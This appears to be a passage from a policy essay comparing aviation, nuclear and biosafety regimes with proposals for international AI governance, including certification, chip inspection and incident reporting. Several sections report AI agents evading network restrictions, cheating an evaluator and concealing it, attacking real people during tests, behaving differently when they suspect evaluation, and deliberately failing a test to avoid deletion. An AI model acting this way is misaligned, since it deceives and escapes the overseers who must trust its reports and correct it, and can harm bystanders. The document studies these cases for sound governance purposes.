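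Canada comes closest to having a national rate of laboratory exposures, because it has required licensed laboratories to report them since December 2015. In 2016, laboratories holding a total of 835 licences reported 46 incidents that exposed 100 people. The rate is still rough, because one licence may cover a single room or a whole university. American laboratories report around 200 possible releases of select agents a year, most of which make nobody ill.

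The best-documented escapes involve SARS. After the epidemic ended in July 2003, the virus infected laboratory workers in three places within a year. In Singapore, a student caught it from a contaminated sample of another virus. In Taipei, a scientist caught it while cleaning up a spill in a maximum-containment laboratory. In Beijing, researchers caught it after colleagues failed to kill the virus properly. Nine people fell ill there, and one researcher's mother died. None of these laboratories was primitive, and the failures were mostly in technique and supervision, which supports WHO's later decision to put less emphasis on buildings.

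Britain had a similar failure in 2007, when foot-and-mouth virus leaked from old drains at the Pirbright research site and infected cattle on nearby farms. As in Japan, the regulator had an interest in the work it oversaw, because the government department that licensed the site was also a major customer of a laboratory there.

The deadliest case may be an influenza virus that appeared in China and the Soviet Union in 1977 and spread around the world. One common estimate is that it killed 700,000 people. The virus was almost identical to strains from about 1950. Influenza viruses change constantly as they circulate, so this one had almost certainly been kept in a freezer since then. Scientists still disagree about whether it escaped from a laboratory or came from a trial of a live vaccine that researchers had not weakened enough.

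The origin of COVID-19 is also unresolved. A WHO expert group reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence suggested an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information it needed. If either pandemic began with research, that one event killed far more people than all the confirmed laboratory accidents combined. An accurate count of small accidents would then be a poor measure of the total harm.

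### Whether weak performers gain the most

Supporters of international standards often argue that the standards help the weakest countries more than the strongest, which already have strict rules of their own. In aviation, this depends on how one measures the gain. Barnett and Reig Torra divide countries into three groups by safety record. In 2018–2022, the death risk per boarding was 36.5 times as high in the weakest group as in the strongest, which includes the United States, the EU, China and Japan. Risk roughly halved both in the weakest group and elsewhere, so it fell more in the weakest group in absolute terms, but those countries did not catch up in relative terms.

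The higher-risk group gained far more in absolute terms. Its risk fell from about one death per 1.1 million boardings to one per 2.2 million, which avoids some 450 deaths per billion boardings. The strongest group's risk is about one death per 80 million boardings, so eliminating it would avoid only 12 or 13 deaths per billion.

The middle group had the same low risk as the strongest. It includes India, Mexico and Thailand, all of which the FAA has downgraded at some point. Their record shows that countries outside the richest group can make flying very safe, but not that the downgrades were responsible, since Thailand spent all of 2018–2022 in the FAA's lower category. Countries were grouped by their safety records, which makes the gap between the weakest group and the others look larger than grouping by income or region would.

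The strongest regulators seem to benefit more from scrutiny by their peers than from ICAO's minimum standards. Europe's separate review of the Boeing 737 MAX checked the FAA's work in a way that no audit had.

In nuclear power, the clearest improvement among weak performers came when Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia closed old reactors, which the EU had made a condition of membership. Russia and Armenia belong to the same safety convention as those countries and still run reactors of similar designs, which they have upgraded with the help of foreign money and advice. Fukushima also makes it harder to say which countries are weak performers, because few reviewers would have put Japan in that group in 2010.

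There is no evidence either way on whether the standards have reduced laboratory accidents. Surveys miss unlicensed laboratories, such as the one in a warehouse in Reedley, and the countries with the least oversight report the fewest accidents.

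## Which conditions hold for advanced AI

As of late 2026, advanced AI fully meets none of the eight conditions that helped the older safety regimes work, though it partly meets several. On these conditions, AI resembles biology more often than it resembles nuclear technology, the usual comparison, and biology has the weakest international safety rules.

| Condition | Does AI meet it? | Closest precedent |
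|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the hazard | Partly: experts accept that it exists, but not its size | Recombinant DNA in the 1970s |
| Engineering practice to write down | For containing models, but not for shaping their goals | Pathogen laboratories |
| Tests that measure safety | Mostly not | Biological weapons inspections |
| Change slower than rule-making | Not for detailed rules | Research on dangerous pathogens |
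| A chokepoint | For training new frontier models, but not for models already released | Uranium before release, pathogens after it |
| Benefits from joining | Weakly | Nuclear power safety |
| Capable national regulators | In a few countries | Aircraft certification |
| Safety separate from military advantage | Mostly not | Atomic energy in 1946 |

### Agreement on the hazard

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" argue that governments do not share a sense of alarm about AI. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whose work Hatz reviews, contrasts the disagreement over AI's risks with the united response to the bombing of Hiroshima. Wasil also wrote in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024) that the danger of the atomic bomb was clear, whereas experts still debated whether, when and how AI might threaten global security.

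History gives limited support to the argument that international agreement depends on a disaster. The alarm after Hiroshima produced the Baruch Plan, which failed, while delegates at the Chicago conference agreed on aviation standards without a comparable disaster. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected agreement on AI to grow gradually out of existing government work, such as summits, shared scientific reports and joint testing. Safety standards also need narrower agreement than disarmament does, because their drafters mainly have to know which accidents they are trying to prevent.

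Governments now have a common description of one such accident. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts. The following July the panel warned in its preliminary report that nobody could guarantee AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Le Poidevin of Reuters. In September 2026 it examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The panel's web page for its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes agents that got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, without a human directing the individual steps. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

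The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

Four days after the brief appeared, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing. This objection concerns the panel's independence rather than its account of the incident, but it could still damage the panel's authority. Tony Oweke, who has negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that such bodies lose authority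 unless they balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the preliminary report for defining AI with hardly any reference to the people who develop and train it. The criticism is about who is responsible for harm, which standards have to settle. The Convention on Nuclear Safety did so by giving the main responsibility to a plant's licence holder.

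Experts broadly agree that AI agents can escape their operators' control, but disagree about how much damage this could do. Biologists were in a similar position at Asilomar in 1975, when they adopted precautions for recombinant DNA research before anyone had fallen ill and without knowing whether anyone would.

### Engineering practice to write down

ICAO's founders could draft twelve technical annexes in a few weeks because people who flew and maintained aircraft already knew most of what belonged in them. AI developers have comparable knowledge about only part of their work.

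In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew two lessons from the Hugging Face incident. The first was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. A standard could require these now. The second was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. No standard can yet specify how to prevent this reliably. Researchers who met in Singapore in May 2026 were still agreeing on which problems to study first, and published their list as Singapore AISI's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

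The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, learned from its own accident which safety measures can be written down. During one of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it made before resuming most of its testing. The institute tightened control over internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them. These are ordinary containment measures that any developer could adopt.

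Belfield suggests borrowing the "safety case" from nuclear power. A plant's operator gives the regulator a structured argument, with evidence, that the plant is acceptably safe, and an AI company could do the same before training a large model. But a nuclear engineer can support the argument with decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. An AI developer has good evidence about physical security and network restrictions, but much less about how the finished model will behave.

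Pathogen laboratories are the closest precedent. Their staff cannot make Ebola virus harmless, so the rules concern sealed rooms, protective suits and training. The comparison understates the difficulty of containing AI in one respect, because a virus cannot understand safeguards and plan around them. The UN panel doubts that today's AI safeguards will work once agents can do so.

### Tests that measure safety

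An aircraft wing bends in a test rig much as it does in flight, but AI models may behave differently when they detect a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when the institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 for misalignment, in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an evaluation.

A model can suspect a test and still behave normally, so how often the suspicion changes its behaviour matters more than how often it arises. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made, up from 32–36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company did not report whether this awareness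 made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in 7 per cent when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

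Models can also hide their capabilities. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model found a note saying that models with high scores in chemistry would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers, then submitted enough wrong ones to fail.

A model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse as well as better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the British institute's July accident in simulations. In the original test, Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people through software they relied on. In the re-creations, it often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour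 just because the model seemed to think nothing was real.

Tests of ability are more informative than tests of intention. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards against hacking turned off, broke into a simulated, well-defended network in every completed run. This is strong evidence that they have this ability. A failure would have been weaker evidence that they lack it, since a model might hold back or succeed later with better tools.

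Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that outside testers now need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings, but few have it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. They define four levels of assurance, the lowest of which corresponds to the best current practice. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

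Regulators can sometimes prove that a model is dangerous, but they cannot yet prove that one is safe. American officials raised a similar problem with biological weapons inspections in 2001, arguing that a clean result might give false reassurance. IAEA safeguards inspectors also have to allow for deception, but they can check for it by weighing the uranium.

### A pace that rule-makers can match

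The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Most ICAO proposals take about two years to be adopted, so a standard proposed when the index appeared would still be in draft.

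Freelance work is a poor measure of danger, but AI systems' hacking ability has also grown quickly. In April 2026, UK AISI reported the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It then built harder tests, and by 1 December OpenAI's models had solved the hardest of them. The institute has studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the pace of development as "extraordinary".

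Precise rules in AI law can quickly become outdated. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that this threshold misses models that do more of their computing after training, for example by reasoning at length or trying a problem many times. In the paper's illustration, a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ operations to train might take only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU threshold, if the model computes more when it answers. A developer could therefore stay below the threshold with a model as capable as one that exceeds it.

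General duties last longer than specific ones. A requirement to isolate dangerous tests or report escapes would have made as much sense in 2024 as it does now. Evidence of compliance goes out of date faster, because companies constantly adjust their models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings may become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

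AI changes faster than any technology the older regimes had to cover, and biology is again the closest precedent. The US National Institutes of Health could relax its recombinant DNA rules as evidence came in because they were grant conditions, not a treaty. The newer American policy on dangerous pathogen research defines its scope by outcomes instead of a list of organisms, so it does not need revising for each new organism.

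### Chips and downloadable models

Many critics of the nuclear analogy think it fails because AI is hard to inspect. Ian Stewart, a nuclear policy expert, stresses that AI is digital and hard to detect. Chesterman, and Law and Ho, similarly argue that fast-changing software spreads in ways that nuclear material does not. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy called verification practically impossible in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), citing the secrecy of advanced projects, the number of users and the many systems that AI can be built into.

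Others reply that inspectors could check the hardware. Backovsky and Bryson note that all computing takes space and energy, and that American export controls on advanced chips already resemble controls on nuclear equipment. Mauricio Baker studied how nuclear arms treaties are verified and concluded that verifying an AI agreement could become about as difficult as tasks nuclear inspectors have managed, if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip secretly being used for a large training run might not respond in time, and the auditor would learn nothing else about its work.

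Belfield adds that fewer companies supply AI chips than nuclear equipment. Each item on the international nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The largest training runs also need huge, visible data centres that only a few companies can afford.

These arguments are convincing about the training of new frontier models. They have much less force once a developer publishes a model's files for anyone to download, which makes it an "open-weight" model. Two recent estimates compare such models with closed ones, whose developers keep the files to themselves:

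| Estimate | Open-weight models tested | How far behind closed models in hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research group | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months, compared with 6–10 months through most of 2025 |

The Epoch AI figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. UK AISI used different tests, so the small difference between the estimates means little.

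Chinese companies built all three models while the United States was restricting their access to advanced chips. The restrictions may well have slowed the companies but did not stop them from following closely. Since 19 November 2026, American rules have also required licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. This closes a gap that let companies use chips abroad without importing them, but it cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

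Uranium stays where inspectors counted it unless someone moves it, but a downloaded model can be copied, much as a bacterial culture can be grown, and anyone with suitable computers can run the copies. Further training can remove a model's built-in refusals. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI in use and finds that fifteen rely on technology that companies already operate. Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a government with advanced capabilities that runs the model itself.

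A chokepoint therefore exists at the training stage, and on current estimates it gives governments about half a year before a similar hacking ability becomes freely available. The chokepoint also depends on training continuing to require large amounts of computing. Belfield accepted that the argument would weaken if developers found much more efficient methods or could spread training across many sites. Ansari thinks training compute has already stopped determining what the best models can do.

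### Benefits from joining

Airlines gain access to foreign airports when their governments follow ICAO standards, and crews are safer when every airport uses the same signals. An AI model can work abroad without common international rules. A developer can build a model to comply with one country's law and sell it in another, much as a power company could build a reactor with only its own government's licence.

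Several writers propose giving countries an incentive to take part. Wasil and colleagues observe that both the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons offer members help with peaceful uses. Belfield would make access to advanced chips depend on taking part. His proposal could work while chips are scarce, but the IAEA lost similar influence when countries bought reactors directly from suppliers, and countries today can download a capable model without permission. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could lose ground to these cheaper alternatives. If it did, any bargain built on access to American technology would weaken too.

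The leading countries already have the chips, so they need a different reason to join. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, doubt that the major powers will agree on much until they share an idea of what stability in AI would look like.

The most promising shared benefit is information about incidents. The UN panel notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Copies of the same model probably share the same faults, as all Boeing 737 MAX aircraft did, so a warning from one user can help thousands of others. But the incentive to join is now about as weak as it was in nuclear power safety, where governments benefited from their neighbours' caution but lost no trade by staying out.

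### Capable national regulators

ICAO and the IAEA leave most safety work to national authorities, and the weakness of many of those authorities has been one of the main problems for both organizations. AI may need fewer national authorities than aviation, because airliners fly to nearly every country, while only a handful of companies train frontier models, in a few countries. Belfield wrote in 2024 that an international network of government AI safety institutes included ten countries and the EU's AI Office.

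Some of these bodies can do demanding technical work. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Governments can therefore examine a foreign model without waiting for its home regulator, which is harder to do with a foreign reactor.

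However, the British institute is a research organisation and cannot order a model out of use the way an aviation authority can ground an aircraft. Its July accident also shows that testing dangerous systems is hazardous. The institute had to suspend its riskiest cybersecurity tests while it improved its security, so for a time Britain had less information about the models that most needed testing. A less experienced institute in another country might not have noticed the problem.

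Outside testers also depend on the companies they examine. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers who share private information can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The FAA similarly relied heavily on Boeing's employees before the 737 MAX crashes, but it had the legal power to refuse a certificate.

### Separating safety from military advantage

Governments found it easier to cooperate on safety when they could leave weapons out. A country can explain how its reactors' emergency pumps work, for example, without helping anyone build a bomb. The Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only civil nuclear power plants.

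A test of whether an AI model can break into a protected network measures both a safety risk and a military capability. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, ranks models in a "Cyber Weapon Index" and urges the United States to achieve cyber "overmatch". The company stands to gain from spending towards that goal, so its report is weak evidence about the size of the threat. But it shows how easily such test results can be used to argue for an arms race.

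Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz summarises, studied when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing simple measures needed little trust, but more complex ones required engineers to work together closely, which risked exposing secrets. By that reasoning, rival governments could exchange advice on isolating test systems fairly easily, but would hesitate to share detailed results about what their best models can do. The UN panel avoids part of this difficulty because its mandate covers only non-military AI, though it still has to deal with models that have both civilian and military uses.

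On this condition AI most resembles atomic energy in 1946, when thorough inspections would also have revealed military targets.

### Whether the analogies help

Hatz's review covers 43 works that draw on nuclear history to recommend something about AI, and defends the practice even where the nuclear model does not fit. It identifies three uses that survive the critics' objections:

- Nuclear history supplies concepts. One study combines the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race, and suggests that spending more on safety could increase the danger if it encourages companies to release immature systems sooner.
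- It supplies warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord found that even the security at Los Alamos did not stop Soviet spies, and concluded that a leading AI project should not postpone its safety work in the belief that it can keep its lead secret.
- It makes ambitious ideas respectable. Politicians once seriously discussed international ownership of uranium, so proposals for international control of AI chips are not absurd on their face.

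This is a fair answer to people who reject the analogy because AI is not uranium. However, Hatz left out works that made no recommendation or did not engage closely with a nuclear case. The remaining works were probably by people who had found something to learn, so the review is better evidence of what the analogy can offer than of how often it misleads. The review's three uses of the analogy also give little support for copying the IAEA.

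In a 2024 study, also in Hatz's review, Cha treats nuclear safety regulation as a closer model for AI than safeguards, but accepts that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material and that private companies lead AI development. The comparison has strengths because nuclear regulators license a few large operators, protect commercial secrets and expect the operator to prove that a plant is safe. Hatz describes the studies of domestic safety regulation as quite optimistic. The international part of the nuclear safety system transfers less well because it consists mostly of voluntary standards and a peer review every three years, and an AI company may replace its models several times between reviews.

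The aviation analogy is strongest on learning from accidents. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, cited aviation among the fields that had learned to manage high-risk systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of protection, but warned that these practices "may not be enough" for more capable agents. The analogy is weaker on enforcement, because governments can stop an unsafe airliner from landing but have no equivalent way to keep out an AI model distributed as a file.

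AI shares more of its difficulties with biosafety than with nuclear power or aviation. In both fields, hazards can be copied, equipment has many ordinary uses, and a single day's inspection reveals little. This comparison is unwelcome to supporters of a strong international agency for AI, because governments have never agreed to routine international inspection of laboratories. However, training a new frontier model is easier to detect than growing a dangerous pathogen, because it still takes a data centre that is very hard to hide, while someone can grow a pathogen in a small laboratory that nobody has heard of.

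## Proposed AI institutions modelled on these regimes

One of the main proposals for an international AI body would have it audit governments, as ICAO does. Another would have it inspect the data centres where companies train models, much as the IAEA inspects nuclear material. Of two milder designs, one starts with shared technical standards and the other with a general treaty. Governments had adopted none of these proposals by early December 2026, although American and Chinese officials had discussed warning each other about serious AI incidents.

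### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would audit governments and leave companies to national regulators, as ICAO does. The paper also draws on the International Maritime Organization, which sets shipping rules, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-money-laundering standards and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Its proposal excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes.

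To earn a certificate, a country would need laws that match the organization's standards and a regulator able to enforce them. In one version, the regulator would license models whose training takes more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies and would have to account for every advanced chip they bought. Under this proposal, the organization would be expected to adjust the threshold over time.

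Suppose a country called Arcadia has one company that trains frontier models. Its parliament has passed a licensing law, which the auditors approve. They then ask for records and find that the regulator has four inspectors and has never compared a declared training run with what the data centre actually did, so the organization refuses to certify Arcadia.

Certified countries now apply their own laws. The United States stops exporting advanced chips to Arcadia. Germany bars the Arcadian company's chatbot and a French medical program that contains its model, because the rule covers a product's whole supply chain. The French firm switches to another model. The Arcadian company has lost business because of its regulator's failings, as Indian airlines did in 2014, so it presses the government to hire inspectors. Arcadia could also ask the organization to monitor the company on its behalf, while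 keeping the power to punish violations itself. When the auditors are satisfied, Arcadia gets its certificate and trade resumes.

In aviation, each government decides for itself whether to restrict airlines from a country with poor safety oversight. Trager and colleagues suggest a stricter option for AI, in which a country must restrict trade with uncertified countries to keep its own certificate. A country that kept buying from an uncertified one could lose access to other markets too. This would stop governments from leaving enforcement to one another. They acknowledge that such an agreement would be harder to launch and might collapse if a large market left.

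The plan's main weakness is that customs checks cannot stop people from downloading a model. The paper acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further. Trade restrictions would still affect any company that sells openly in a large market, such as the French firm in the example, but not someone who downloads an Arcadian model and runs it privately. This gap matters more now that downloadable models are about half a year behind the best closed ones.

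Rival governments might also use the organization to learn trade secrets. Having national regulators oversee the companies would prevent much of this, because international staff would not need to enter the leading companies. But the people who write the standards may still need secret knowledge. For example, if a company finds a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, the licensing threshold would be out of date, but explaining why could help competitors copy the method. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's precautions for handling national intelligence, such as briefing only the director general and a few staff. A government could also recommend a standard without giving the technical reasons. Even with these precautions, Trager and colleagues expect governments to withhold some useful information.

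The restrictions would also have to survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization. Its rules allow measures that protect life or national security, but not disguised protectionism. A panel would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. According to the paper, the restrictions would probably pass if they reduced risk and followed agreed international standards.

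That argument works best if nearly every country can help write the standards. Under WTO rules, a standards body counts as international only if all WTO members can join, so standards written by a small group of countries would carry less weight. In the 2006 dispute over genetically modified crops, the WTO panel refused to apply the Cartagena Protocol against countries that had not joined it, and Arcadia could make a similar argument.

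### Inspecting computing power

The International AI Agency that Belfield proposed in 2024 would check individual companies and data centres. Like the IAEA, it would write standards, carry out inspections and help its members use the technology, for example by providing training and computing equipment. Its rules would cover training runs above a computing threshold, which was about 10²⁶ operations at the time of the proposal. Only a few companies could afford runs that large.

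A company planning such a run would notify its own government and submit a risk assessment. The international agency would monitor data centres remotely for compliance with its standards. Later, its auditors might visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would do for chips roughly what the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear material. Governments would give every advanced chip an identity number and enter it in a registry. They would track chips from owner to owner, with random audits, and eventually build monitoring features into the chips. Countries could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their AI regulation. This requirement partly resembles certification by Trager's organization, and Belfield describes the two plans as points on a spectrum.

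The IAEA normally reviews a nuclear plant's safety only by invitation. Belfield overstates the agency's role in the nuclear comparison by writing that it "monitors the safety and security of facilities like nuclear power plants". An agency that could inspect AI projects for safety would have a power that governments refused to give the IAEA in 1994.

Trager and colleagues point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspections apply only to countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to begin by inspecting the countries with the most advanced AI, chiefly the United States and China, which are also best able to refuse. Trager and colleagues also think that referring violations to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA does, would be too political and too slow for AI.

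Belfield proposes starting with small steps. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The AI agency could start by checking whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, then move to remote monitoring, and attempt visits last. This fairly describes how the IAEA's inspections developed, but they developed furthest in countries that had given up nuclear weapons.

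National institutes already test frontier models and sometimes work together, so some of the early steps have happened. These institutes are also central to a less ambitious plan from OpenAI.

### Standards written by safety institutes

On 21 September 2026, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI asked the United States to lead an international effort to write technical standards for frontier models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reports that the work would build on AI safety institutes in ten countries, which include Britain, Japan, India and Kenya but not China. It would run through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and national industry bodies.

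OpenAI is particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, its term for AI systems that do more and more of the work of developing their successors. It wants standard ways to measure how much of a company's research AI already does on its own. It also wants rules on which automated research a human must review immediately, and a common system for classifying and reporting incidents.

OpenAI stressed that these standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put them into law. OpenAI cited aviation as a model, but ICAO standards apply by default, and countries may refuse foreign aircraft that do not meet them. The proposal is closer to the IAEA's voluntary reactor standards, with AI institutes in place of the IAEA's committees of regulators.

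Companies could ignore such a standard wherever no government had adopted it, and they would help to write it. Supporters can reply that a group of institutes could revise a test much faster than governments could amend a treaty, and that voluntary standards have shaped binding rules before. The IAEA's reactor standards did so in Britain and Finland, for example. However, nuclear regulators in those countries could already refuse to license a plant, and the British AI institute has no such power over models.

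A week later, OpenAI asked for more in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called the full safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making one as rigorous for AI is difficult.

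OpenAI next proposed limiting how far AI systems may exceed human abilities and raising the limit in stages. At each threshold, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI did not say where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check.

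Nuclear regulators set "hold points" in the construction and start-up of a reactor, and the company cannot go on to the next stage until the regulator agrees. OpenAI would need equivalent hold points for its thresholds to have much effect, and its September plan left approval to individual governments. The company has a commercial reason to want them. It says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground to competitors.

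Governments would also need to trust one another's tests before they could accept them the way they accept one another's pilot licences. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI supports the Appia Foundation's work on a shared technical language for this purpose.

### A treaty with later protocols

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested on 26 September that governments explore a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. As Garekar explains, such a treaty sets out principles and creates institutions for further cooperation. Countries can then negotiate detailed protocols on particular subjects. President Erdoğan of Turkey also called for a common international legal framework for AI.

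Garekar compares the idea with the UN climate convention, but the treaties on the ozone layer are a more encouraging precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on ozone-destroying chemicals. Governments added limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol, which also restricts trade in the chemicals with non-members. Members can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the result binds all of them without separate ratification. An AI protocol could use the same methods to combine certification with faster rule-making.

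Balakrishnan wants rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. A protocol on testing would face the same technical problems as any other AI standard. Governments could agree much sooner on a protocol requiring them to report incidents.

Framework conventions can be very slow. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992 and its first protocol, at Kyoto, in 1997. The protocol took effect in 2005, and the United States never ratified it. A country can also stay out of a convention entirely, as the United States did with the Convention on Biological Diversity. Large nuclear states rejected a similar design for reactor safety in the early 1990s because they did not want technical protocols to follow.

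Supporters of a framework can answer that it lets governments start work before they agree on the details. The Montreal Protocol shows that agreeing on the details need not take long, though it helped that the few companies making most of the chemicals could develop substitutes. A few companies also train the frontier AI models, but they have no safer product to sell instead.

### Reporting AI incidents

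The United States and China have come closest to agreement on warning each other about AI incidents. On the weekend of 19–20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that posed a national security risk, according to *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks* (Curi, 2026). A week later, Garekar still described the effort as being at an early stage.

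The United States and China could borrow from a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. They made that promise during an arms race and without inspections. However, a dangerous AI incident is much harder to recognise than a nuclear detonation, so American and Chinese officials would first have to agree on what to report.

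OpenAI's proposed severity levels could help with this. Curi reports that the company wants standards for incidents during testing as well as after release. The levels resemble the international scale for nuclear events. Early ratings on that scale can be far too low, as Japan's were after the Fukushima accident, so a government receiving an AI warning would also need the facts behind the rating.

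Existing laws have failed to cover important AI incidents or required too little investigation of them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the research centre GovAI, examines how these laws applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Shared severity levels might have settled whether OpenAI had to report the breach, but an independent investigation would need a rule more like aviation's Annex 13.

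António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has also asked for more openness about near misses. AI developers might be more willing to describe an agent that almost escaped if they reported it to an organisation other than their regulator, as pilots do when they report to NASA, though they would still worry about competitors.

### Calls for international oversight

Political support for some kind of international arrangement grew quickly in 2026. In July, 170 countries took part in the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. Two of its co-leads, Costa Rica's technology minister Paula Bogantes Zamora and Rebecca Finlay, want developers to release new systems only after independent testing against agreed thresholds (*We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, 2026). They asked the UN to assemble a common safety baseline from existing codes and engineering standards. They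 also proposed a formal channel between the UN's scientific panel and the diplomats, and a fund to help poorer countries take part.

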